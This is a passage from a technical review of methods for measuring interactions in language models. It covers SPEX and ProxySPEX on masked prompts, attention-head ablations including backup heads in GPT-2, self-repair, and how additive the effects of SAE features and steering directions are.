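F(\text{fails})&=\tfrac14(1-1+2-2)=0\\
F(\text{never, fails})&=\tfrac14(1+1+2+2)=1.5
\end{aligned}
$$

When each word is kept with probability one half, a word's main effect is −2 times its coefficient, so it is 1 for "never" and 0 for "fails". With only two words, their interaction is 6, which is four times the pair's coefficient.

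The squared coefficients, excluding that of the empty set, add up to the variance of the response over random masks. Here, the variance is 0.25 + 0 + 2.25 = 2.5, and 90 per cent of it comes from the pair. Faithfulness is the share of variance that a simpler model predicts, so even the best additive model would have a faithfulness of only 0.1. A linear screen would also drop "fails", because its main effect is zero.

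### SPEX and the search for a few large coefficients

A review of 400 words has 2⁴⁰⁰ Fourier coefficients. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that most of these involve few words. It designs its masks so that the coefficients add up in groups. If a group contains only one large coefficient, further masks flip the sign of the group's total in a pattern that reveals which words the coefficient belongs to. An error-correcting code, like those used against noise in digital communications, keeps the group's small coefficients from corrupting the pattern. SPEX then subtracts this large coefficient, which may leave another group with only one, and repeats the process.

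This avoids listing every possible interaction, but it takes 16,128 runs for a prompt with about ten units and 43,008 for one with a thousand or more. The table compares the results with the better of two linear models fitted to masked prompts. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several articles, and DROP has questions that require counting, sorting or adding up facts in a passage.

| Data | Units in the prompt | Faithfulness, SPEX | Faithfulness, best linear model | Average number of coefficients in SPEX |
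|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 57 |

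With this many runs, a linear model's coefficients are fairly accurate, so its faithfulness is close to the share of the variance that is additive. Sentiment is therefore mostly additive, but answering a question from a few sentences is not. For the shortest HotpotQA prompts, Kang and colleagues could also fit models containing every interaction up to a given size. Faithfulness rose from 0.38 with single sentences to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with groups of three and 0.84 with groups of four. A search limited to pairs, like the one in the gallstone study, would have missed the interactions that raised faithfulness from 0.63 to 0.84.

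Sparsity also holds only partly. In the longest reviews, about 41 per cent of the variance was not additive, and SPEX recovered 12 of those percentage points. The rest could be many small interactions, or larger ones that SPEX missed with the runs it had.

### ProxySPEX fits the trees first

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, replace the coded masks with random ones and the decoding with boosted trees. The procedure has five steps:

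1. Mask each unit of the prompt with probability one half, many times over.
2. Run the model on each masked prompt and record the response.
3. Fit boosted trees that predict the response from the list of units in place. Cross-validation chooses the number of trees (500 to 5,000), their depth and how much each tree contributes.
4. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.
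5. Re-estimate the remaining coefficients by regression on the same runs, if this lowers the cross-validated error.

The conversion in step 4 starts at the end points of a tree and works upwards. An end point has one coefficient, which is for the empty set and equals the end point's value. At a split on unit i, let a be the coefficient of a set in the branch where i is missing, and b the coefficient of the same set in the branch where i is present. The combined tree has the coefficient (a + b)/2 for that set and (a − b)/2 for the set with i added.

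Suppose a tree splits on "never" and then, in both branches, on "fails". The branch without "never" ends in the values 1 and −2, which give coefficients of −0.5 for the empty set and 1.5 for "fails". The branch with "never" ends in −1 and 2, which give 0.5 and −1.5. Combining the two branches gives 0 for the empty set, −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1.5 for the pair, as before. The coefficients of an ensemble are the sums of its trees' coefficients.

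The Fourier coefficient of a pair is a better measure of interaction than the pair score in the gallstone study, which counts how often one variable follows another in a tree. If a tree splits on two units and its end points are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the pair score counts an interaction, but the Fourier coefficient is (0 − 1 − 1 + 2)/4 = 0. False interactions in different trees can also cancel when their coefficients are summed, whereas counts only accumulate. The conversion would work equally well for BART when every unit is either on or off. Each draw would give a coefficient for every pair, and the spread across draws would show how uncertain the interaction is.

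ProxySPEX differs from the clinical procedure mainly in the order of its stages. Chakraborty and Mukherjee discarded 25 of 38 variables before fitting any trees, whereas ProxySPEX fits the trees to every unit and only then makes the result sparse. A tree that has split on "never" can therefore still split on "fails", even though "fails" has no main effect. With the optional regression at the end, the sequence resembles Luo, Hudson and colleagues' method for chemical mixtures, which runs a random forest before the adaptive LASSO. However, their forest discards whole variables, while ProxySPEX discards individual coefficients, so a word can lose its main effect and keep its interactions.

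### Results on four datasets

Butler and colleagues tested the method on 20 film reviews and 50 examples from each of three other datasets.

| Dataset | Units | Model | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT, a small text classifier | score for a positive review |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | Llama | how likely the model is to give its original answer |
| DROP | 256–512 words | Llama | how likely the model is to give its original answer |
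| MS-COCO, images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP, which matches images with text | the error that CLIP's training minimises |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of Llama. The main text names versions with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix names one with 3 billion.

The number of training masks was α·n·log₂n, with α equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8. For a 400-word review, this means about 6,900 to 27,700 runs. Butler and colleagues then measured faithfulness on 1,000 new masks for each example.

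On average, ProxySPEX was 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than the LASSO. It was already ahead with few masks, and its lead grew as masks were added because the LASSO's faithfulness levelled off. An additive model's faithfulness has a fixed limit, and more masks can only bring the model closer to it. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the largest numbers of masks.

ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness on the film reviews and the image captions. The saving in total time was smaller, about threefold on the reviews and fivefold on the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a larger model, each call takes longer, so the time saving should be closer to tenfold.

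On the same two datasets, about 200 coefficients gave practically the same faithfulness as the full set. This is a sparse description, since a 400-word review has 400 possible main effects before counting interactions. But 200 coefficients can still involve most of the words in a review, so the sparsity does not imply that only a few words matter.

Butler and colleagues also used each method to choose the units whose removal from the full prompt would change the output most. With an additive model, this means taking the units with the largest coefficients. With interactions, the best set depends on how its units combine, so the researchers solved an optimisation problem over whole sets. Removing the units chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those chosen by the LASSO.

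None of this checks individual interactions directly, but faithfulness limits how wrong their coefficients can be, because the squared errors of all the coefficients add up to the unexplained variance. At a faithfulness of 0.75, a single coefficient could be wrong by up to half a standard deviation of the response, although the error is normally spread over many coefficients.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, also want interpretations to stay much the same under reasonable changes to the data, and want experts to review them alongside deliberately false examples. Yu helped to develop both SPEX and ProxySPEX, yet the paper lists SPEX among the methods that have difficulty meeting some of its standards. Its example of good practice is the iterative random forest, which refits the trees to resampled data and keeps only the interactions that recur.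 ProxySPEX could do the same with the runs it already has, without any more model calls.

### How often interactions come with main effects

Because boosted trees did badly in the synthetic tests when interactions had no hierarchy, Butler and colleagues measured how much hierarchy there is in real models. Their direct subset rate starts from the k largest Fourier coefficients. For each one, it removes one unit at a time from the set and counts how many of the resulting smaller sets are also among the k largest:

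$$\mathrm{DSR}=\frac1k\sum_{S\in\mathcal F_k}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\{S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\}$$

Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three count fully, the empty set by convention. The set {1, 3} counts half, because removing 3 leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The rate is 3.5/4, or 87.5 per cent.

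The measured rate was above 80 per cent for every k that Butler and colleagues tried. They used 20 samples from the film reviews and image captions, and ran SPEX on each until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because single units count fully whenever the empty set is on the list. If the 200 largest coefficients were those of the empty set, 149 single words and 50 pairs drawn only from other words, the rate would still be 75 per cent, even though no word in any pair would have its own main effect on the list.

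The paper's appendix reports two stricter, more informative measures. The staircase rate is the share of coefficients that can be built up one unit at a time through others on the list. For a pair, this means weak heredity, where at least one member has a main effect. The rate was close to 100 per cent. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of coefficients whose subsets are all on the list, which for a pair means strong heredity. It was lower and fell somewhat as k grew, although Butler and colleagues still regard it as strong support for hierarchy. Weaker interactions were thus more likely to include a unit without a sizeable main effect. The pair "never" and "fails" in the worked example has weak but not strong heredity.

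High rates come partly from the Fourier representation. When a behaviour needs three words together, the eight coefficients for their subsets all have size 1/8. All three rates are then 100 per cent, even though the behaviour never appears with only one or two of the words. This is not a problem for judging a linear screen, because the screen relies on the same averages over half-masked prompts, but the rates could be different at another keep probability.

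The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The experiments used DistilBERT for the film reviews and CLIP for the captions, and neither model generates text. The evidence for hierarchy in Llama is indirect. Boosted trees predicted its responses on HotpotQA and DROP better than the LASSO did, which would be unlikely if its interactions had no hierarchy.

### Would a linear screen save model calls?

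Running a LASSO on the same masks before fitting the trees would make the trees faster to fit, but it would not reduce the number of model calls, which usually take most of the time. To reduce the calls, the researcher would have to work in two rounds, first using a few hundred masks and a LASSO to choose the words, then using a second set of masks that hides only those words.

With α = 8, searching over 50 words instead of 400 could cut the search from about 27,700 runs to about 2,300. The second round would also use more natural text, because the other 350 words would stay in place. But the researcher would miss every interaction involving a word that failed the screen, and would measure the remaining interactions in only one context.

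No published study seems to have tried this on prompts. The near-perfect staircase rate suggests a compromise: searching for interactions between each surviving word and all the other words. This would keep most of the pairs, but it would mean masking every word again, which would undo most of the saving. Kang and colleagues suggest letting early runs guide the choice of later masks, but leave this to future work. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for context attribution in other ways, by scoring larger blocks of text before smaller ones and by using a smaller language model to prune the candidates. The smaller the substitute model, the less its scores agreed with those of the target model.

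A screen does not have to rely on main effects. For ordinary tables of data, Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, ranks each variable by how much its effect changes with context, and then searches for pairs among the top twelve. The score for unit i is the average size of

$$d_i=\big[f(\text{all})-f(\text{all but } i)\big]-\big[f(i\text{ alone})-f(\text{none})\big]$$

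over different replacement values for the missing variables. In the two-word example, "fails" raises the score by 3 when "never" is present and lowers it by 3 when it is absent. Its d is therefore 6, and it passes easily. If a fixed placeholder replaces each missing word, a prompt of 400 words needs only 802 runs.

The score would still miss a parity of three words, because each word has the same effect alone as in full context. It also relies on prompts with only one word left. In Oh's tests, the method as a whole was slightly less accurate than specialised methods at finding interacting pairs, but those tests did not include language models.

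The most direct successor to ProxySPEX is ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It also fits boosted trees to all the units, with no early screen, but computes the interactions from the trees without going through Fourier coefficients. ProxySHAP can use deep trees without discarding small coefficients, a step they say makes ProxySPEX less accurate. Across 54 datasets covering tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX, often by a wide margin. So imposing sparsity can reduce accuracy even after the trees have been fitted.

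ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions left in the trees' errors and add them to the result. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units. For larger inputs, correcting the estimates for groups of k units among n needs far more than nᵏ⁻¹ runs. For groups of three among 400 words, that means far more than 160,000 runs. With too few runs, the correction can add more noise than it removes.

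Their experiments include a linear model with the interactions as extra columns. It was competitive with the trees and sometimes better, but 400 words would require 79,800 columns for the pairs alone, so trees are most useful when there are too many interactions to list. A researcher can also shorten the list by using larger units, such as phrases or sentences. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) notes that a small set of meaningful units is often enough for studying how interactions are distributed.

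Some tasks may not need interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method was enough to locate attention heads that matter to a particular skill.

### Explanations of single, half-masked prompts

Each of these explanations covers one prompt, and explaining a second review takes thousands of new runs. A finding about "never fails" in one review does not show how the model treats double negatives in general.

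The masked prompts are also unlike anything a user would write. Butler and colleagues replace each missing word with a placeholder. When each word has an even chance of staying, a six-word sentence survives intact in only one of 64 runs, and nearly all masked versions of a 400-word prompt keep between 170 and 230 words. The trees' training data therefore contains no nearly complete prompts, although the aim is to explain the answer to the complete one. High faithfulness shows that the trees predict the model's behaviour on other half-masked prompts, so the removal test, which starts from the full text, is better evidence here. Deleting whole sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, leaves more readable text but cannot separate the effects of two words in the same sentence.

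A researcher can also check an interaction by rewriting the prompt in ordinary language. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It answered incorrectly 92 per cent of the time. SHAP, which gives each word a single score, attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction that combines those two words with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the altered one.

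In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced these words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the error rate almost to zero. This confirms on natural text that the four words together matter more than "trolley" alone. Replacing other groups of four words would show whether the effect is specific to these four, but they do not describe such a control.

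The interaction did not carry over to Llama 3.2 3B, which failed the same puzzle about as often. For that model, SPEX highlighted the closing remark that "you haven't yet stretched" and found a three-way interaction between "you", "haven't" and "yet". When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence containing that remark, accuracy rose from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent, so most of the errors had some other cause.

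## Removing attention heads and SAE features in combination

A researcher can toss a coin to decide whether to remove each attention head or SAE feature, just as she can for each word of a prompt, but here the prompt stays intact. In these experiments, the sum of the separate effects predicts the joint effect well for some units and poorly for others. The accuracy seems to depend largely on which response the researcher records and how many units she removes at once.

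### Attention heads in early, middle and late layers

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX, which fits boosted trees to the results of random removals and extracts interactions from the trees, to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with 96 heads in each group. In each of 5,000 runs, they kept each head in the group with probability one half and set the outputs of the rest to zero. They kept all the heads outside the group, so a typical run removed about 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.

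The response was the share of 120 multiple-choice US history questions from MMLU that the model answered correctly. A run took about 1.7 seconds, so each group needed about two and a half hours on one graphics card. Butler and colleagues fitted a LASSO and ProxySPEX to the same runs, used each to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions.

| Layers | Lead of ProxySPEX over the LASSO with 50%, 66% and 83% of heads kept | Additive share of the fitted response | Interactions within a layer | Interactions between layers |
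|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11%, 2%, 4% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 6%, 1%, 5% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 1%, 3%, 3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

ProxySPEX selected better heads than the LASSO in all nine comparisons. It also did better than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Most of the leads are small, though. The test has 111 questions, so a lead of 1 to 3 per cent is only about one to three questions, and all nine comparisons use the same questions.

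The last three columns divide the variance of the response that the trees predict. A weighted sum of heads accounts for 80 per cent of it in the first layers but only 51 per cent in the last layers, so a linear screen of the last layers would miss about half of what the trees found. Yet ProxySPEX had its smallest average lead in these layers. This may be because the shares do not show how large the variance is, and if removing late heads hardly changes accuracy, half of that variance matters little for pruning.

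Interactions between heads of the same layer make up four fifths of the interaction variance in the last layers, though only about a third of the pairs (1,488 of 4,560) are within a layer. The experiment itself creates a small part of this. To compensate for missing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the rest of the layer, doubling its output when half the heads remained. A head's effect therefore depends on how many other heads in its layer are present. If the effects of a layer's heads were otherwise additive, this scaling would produce interactions worth about 3 per cent of the variance, far less than 39 per cent.

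The choice of response variable probably contributes more. As with log-odds and probabilities for prompts, effects that add on one scale can interact on another. For example, removing two heads together may change the model's choice even if removing either one alone does not. The percentages also leave out whatever the trees failed to predict, and Butler and colleagues do not report how much that was.

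This experiment did not need a linear screen. By the rule that Butler and colleagues used for prompts, searching all 1,024 heads would take about 82,000 runs, or 39 hours at the same speed. The main obstacle is that removing half of all the heads would probably stop the model from answering the questions. A higher keep probability would preserve the behaviour, but the search would then miss heads that matter only when others are missing.

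### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example of such heads is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The response variable was the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. It averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

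Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads then turn attention away from "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name into the answer. To check that they had found every name mover, the researchers removed all three at once, replacing the heads' outputs with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers".

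This is the OR rule with more members. If a backup head matters only when all three name movers are removed, its main effect is proportional to (1 − p)³, where p is the probability of keeping each head. At p = 0.9, that factor is 1/1,000.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how much removing the name movers first helps identify the backup heads. Ranking the other 141 heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model separated the eight backup heads from the rest with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the name movers were gone raised the AUC to 0.94.

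A researcher could therefore screen in rounds by finding the strongest heads, removing them, and ranking the rest again. A decision tree does much the same when it splits on whether a name mover was removed and then searches the runs in which it was. An adaptive LASSO applied only once, before the trees, does not repeat the ranking after the strongest heads are removed.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads from this circuit and all 45 pairs among them. Two of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer, had almost no effect when removed alone but clear effects when removed in pairs, so a screen based on single removals could discard them. Redundancy was strongest between heads of two classes that both detect the repeated name. The induction heads, one of those two classes, showed the strongest cooperation with the S-inhibition heads, which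 use that information.

Random removals can miss important combinations too. Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the whole model and from their 26-head circuit. If the circuit contained everything relevant, each removal should have had the same effect on both, and for ten randomly chosen sets the effects were nearly the same. But a greedy search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap between the two logit differences found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A regression on random subsets can likewise be badly wrong about a rare subset even when it predicts typical ones well.

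### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They also found that removing a layer affected only a few later layers, which suggests that interactions between layers may be fairly sparse.

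*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this compensation, or self-repair, for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next word. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the score rose after the removal.

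Self-repair is a problem for a linear screen only if it hides a unit's main effect, which depends on how the repair happens. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, into three parts. Removing ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and layers contributing more to the answer. The rest came from heads that normally suppress the answer doing so less, and from the normalisation step at the end of the network.

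Suppressing heads are easier to find than backup heads. In the task with Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair to two heads that lower the score of names already in the prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposition is already present in the intact model and is not a response to damage. Suppose head 1 adds 1 to the score and head 2 cancels 0.6 of it:

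$$y=x_1-0.6\,x_1x_2$$

Removing head 1 lowers the score by only 0.4, which looks like repair. When each head is kept with probability p = 0.9, the main effects are 0.46 for head 1 and −0.54 for head 2, so a linear screen would keep both. If the heads were true backups, with either one enough on its own, each would have a main effect of only 0.1.

Normalisation creates another kind of interaction. Before a language model computes its scores, it divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. Because it links each head to all the others, it produces many weak interactions instead of a few strong ones, and a short list of pairs would not describe it well. The effect also depends on how the researcher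 removes the head. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a small model on the words where it mattered most. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the overall size every time, but replacing it with the head's output from an unrelated text did so in only 91 per cent of cases.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that standard tests of an explanation assume that removing one part has the same effect whether or not another is present. Redundancy violates this assumption to degrees that vary widely between models. Removing the five heads in each model that were most active in continuing repeated sequences eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the model's gain from repetition (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026).

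Some heads look redundant only because the response variable is too coarse to show their effects. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that process both images and text when the picture contradicts what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, a group of 21 heads favours the learned answer. In 85.5 per cent of the examples where removing the whole group changed the answer, no single head's removal changed it. But removing individual heads still reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. A linear screen could therefore detect those heads if it used the lead as its response variable, but would often miss them if it used only the final answer.

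### Additive models of tens of thousands of components

Additive models can work well despite self-repair. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) removed random sets of components and fitted a linear regression, with one coefficient per component, to predict the score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor. Each component was small, either a single filter in an image classifier or a single row of weights, or block of ten rows, in a language model. For each example, they tested the regression on new random sets by correlating its predictions with the actual values.

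| Network and task | Components | Runs | Removed in each run | Correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, predicting words in short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions about a text | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

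The squared correlation is the largest share of variance that these predictions could explain after rescaling. By this measure, the additive model accounts for most of GPT-2's response but less than half of Phi-2's. Some of the unexplained variance for Phi-2 is probably estimation error, because it had fewer than two runs per component.

The same experiments show that removing components at random is a better basis for a screen than removing them one at a time. On the photographs, Shah and colleagues predicted each response by adding up the effects of removing single components from the intact network. Those predictions had a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.65 for the regression. The regression's coefficients reflect some of the effect each component has when others are missing.

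However, Shah and colleagues removed only 1 to 10 per cent of the components in these tests, and additive models fit better when less of the network is removed. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.89 with 1 per cent removed and 0.83 with 5 per cent. When 2.5 per cent of the components are removed at random, any given three are all missing in only one run in 64,000, or about three of GPT-2's 200,000 runs. If those three had a backup that mattered only when all of them were missing, almost none of the runs would show its effect, and leaving it out of the regression would barely lower the correlation.

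For some purposes, the additive scores were enough to choose sets of components. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which a small blue square often marked aeroplanes, so adding the square to other pictures reduced its accuracy from 89 to 37 per cent. They compared each component's scores on ten images with and without the square, and removed the 25 components whose scores differed most. Accuracy rose to 84 per cent on images with the square and changed by no more than one percentage point on normal images. This linear screen succeeded without a later search for interactions, in a case where a few components were responsible for the errors and no backup seems to have replaced them.

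### How additive are SAE features?

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) ran the corresponding experiment on SAE features. The features add up to the activations, but later layers are not linear, so the features' effects on behaviour need not add up.

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took one layer and one token position and selected the 16 features with the largest activations. They removed each feature at random with probability one half, subtracting its contribution from the activations. They left everything else unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error, so the network behaves exactly as usual when all 16 features are kept. They ran 384 random subsets per prompt, using 256 to fit the models and 128 to test them.

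Let g(S) be the response when the features in S remain. Their SAE additivity residual is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r=\frac{\min_{a\in\mathcal A_r}E\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\,g(S)}$$

Here 𝒜₁ contains all additive models, which have a constant and one coefficient per feature. 𝒜₂ also allows one coefficient per pair, and so on for larger r. SAR₁ is the share of variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained, which equals one minus that model's faithfulness. For the words "never" and "fails" in the earlier example, SAR₁ would be 0.9.

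The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours, including copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, recalling a fact, and the task with Mary and John. Tests on other layers and four smaller models brought the total to 57 settings. The median SAR₁ was above zero in all of them, as expected for a nonlinear network, so its size matters more. In the 18 main settings, it ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, which means an additive model explained about 92 to 98 per cent of the variance.

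SAR₁ was larger in earlier layers. For name copying in GPT-2 small, it was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.01 at layer 10. The highest reported median was 0.32, for comparing two numbers at layer 8 of Llama. A change in an early layer passes through more of the network before it affects the answer, so features have more opportunities to interact. Name copying in Llama was an exception, with 0.20 at layer 8 and 0.26 at layer 27.

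Butler and colleagues found the opposite trend for attention heads, whose interactions took up a larger share in later layers. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that Ma and colleagues recorded logits, which late layers affect fairly directly, while Butler and colleagues counted correct answers. Repeating the attention-head experiment with logits would show how much of the 49 per cent interaction share in the last layers comes from counting answers as right or wrong.

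### Comparison with rotated features

Additivity could come from the later layers, regardless of which directions are removed. To test this, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions, mixing them into 16 new ones that spanned the same space and had the same total. SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the rotated directions in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for SAE features and 0.120 for rotated directions. For number comparison in the same model, they were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

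So the effects of SAE features are closer to additive than those of arbitrary directions in the same space. Sparsity could partly explain this. Suppose the response is the square of the total contribution. If one feature contributes 2 and the others nothing, the response is 0 without it and 4 with it, and an additive model fits perfectly. If a rotation splits the same total equally between two directions, the response is 0 with neither, 1 with only one and 4 with both. The joint effect is now twice the sum of the separate effects, although the network has not changed. Features can therefore appear additive because they concentrate an effect in one unit, which leaves no other unit for it to interact with.

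Adding pairs to the model improved its predictions in all 18 settings. Ma and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the test subsets, where 1 means complete agreement. It averaged 0.978 for the additive model and 0.996 for the model with pairs. To check whether the gain came merely from having more coefficients, they replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen groups of three. The pairs predicted the ranking better in every setting.

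The additive ranking was already very good, though. When Ma and colleagues used each model to choose the test subset with the highest response, the additive model's choice fell short of the best by 2.7 per cent of the full range, compared with 0.5 per cent for the model with pairs. For features like these, skipping the interaction search would lose little on most prompts.

### Adding steering directions

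The additive model did much worse at predicting the effects of steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that the *CorrSteer* study had published for Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer between 12 and 30. They added the features' directions in 1,024 random combinations and recorded Llama's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro. On combinations not used for fitting, the additive model left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the model with pairs left 39 per cent. Including pairs also raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

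Removal is likely to be more additive than steering. Removing an active feature weakens something that the activations already contain, and the effects of small changes to a smooth function are approximately additive. Consistent with this, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings when Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each contribution. Steering adds a direction whether or not it is relevant to the text, and several additions can push the activations well outside their normal range.

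The two experiments also differ in the layers they changed. All 16 removals were in one layer, so they could interact only through later layers. In the steering experiment, a change at layer 12 altered the activations to which later steps, up to layer 30, added their directions.

The response variable also changed, from logits to the share of correct answers. Accuracy on a limited set of questions moves in steps as borderline answers flip between wrong and right, and neither single effects nor pairs predict these flips well. This could explain why adding pairs did not help consistently within subjects. With 100 questions per subject, the model with pairs had a larger error than the additive model in five of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics.

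The experiment therefore does not show how much of the 64 per cent comes from steering itself. A fair comparison would add and remove the same features in the same layer, with the same logits as the response. The number of directions also matters. In a smaller version of the steering test, SAR₁ rose from 0.26 with six directions to 0.78 with sixteen.

### The sixteen most active features as a screen

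Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so a model with a constant, single effects and pairwise interactions has 137 coefficients, which an ordinary regression can estimate from 256 runs. An SAE with 16,384 features has 134,209,536 pairs, so the same regression would need more than 134 million runs for one prompt. At a hundred runs per second, that would take over two weeks, so a screen is again unavoidable.

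A researcher studying removals at a single position can safely screen out every inactive feature, because removing one changes nothing. In the Gemma-2-2B SAE mentioned earlier, about 41 of 16,384 features are active on an average token, which leaves only about 820 pairs. But most behaviours depend on more than one position. A 50-token prompt would have about 2,050 active features in one layer, counting each position separately, and so about 2.1 million pairs. For steering, inactive features are candidates too.

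Ma and colleagues went further and kept only the 16 most active features. They did not test this screen against other ways of choosing features. A large activation does not guarantee a large effect, as Guo, Li and Chen's example about Turkey showed. If few of the 16 features matter, the residuals could be low because most of the features have little effect on the behaviour and do not interact.

SAR₁ also depends on how many features the researcher includes. When the number of features in Gemma-3 1B increased from six to twenty, SAR₁ rose from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying a name. A low residual among 16 features therefore doesn't guarantee a low residual among a hundred. A researcher could test the screen by selecting 16 features by activation, by gradient and by a LASSO on random removals of all the active features, then measuring how much of the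 full response each set explains.

Another way to limit the number of coefficients is to make the pairs share them. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, do this for a different purpose, which is to rebuild activations more faithfully to how meanings combine. A standard SAE adds up its features, so it cannot represent "Starbucks" as a special combination of "star" and "coffee" unless it has a separate feature for the company. PolySAE adds products of two and three features. For features i and j with activations z, the pairwise term is

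$$\lambda_2\,z_iz_j\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_{ir}u_{jr}\,c_r$$

Each pair of features i and j is counted once for each order. Each feature has R numbers u, each c is a direction in the activations, and λ₂ sets the overall strength. With R = 64, which the paper gives as a typical value, 16,384 features need about a million numbers u to cover all 134 million pairs. No pair is excluded in advance, but the pairs must follow 64 shared patterns.

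Across four language models, Koromilas and colleagues found that PolySAE's features improved simple classifiers by about 8 per cent on average, with similar reconstruction error. The strength of a learned interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06). These interactions concern how features rebuild an activation, not how they jointly change the model's answer. This distinction matters because, across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, Ma and colleagues found that reconstruction error was almost unrelated to errors in the additive model's predictions of behaviour, while prompts with a higher SAR₁ tended to have more of these errors. A researcher could fit the same shared patterns directly to a behavioural response, though a strong interaction between two features might not fit any of them.

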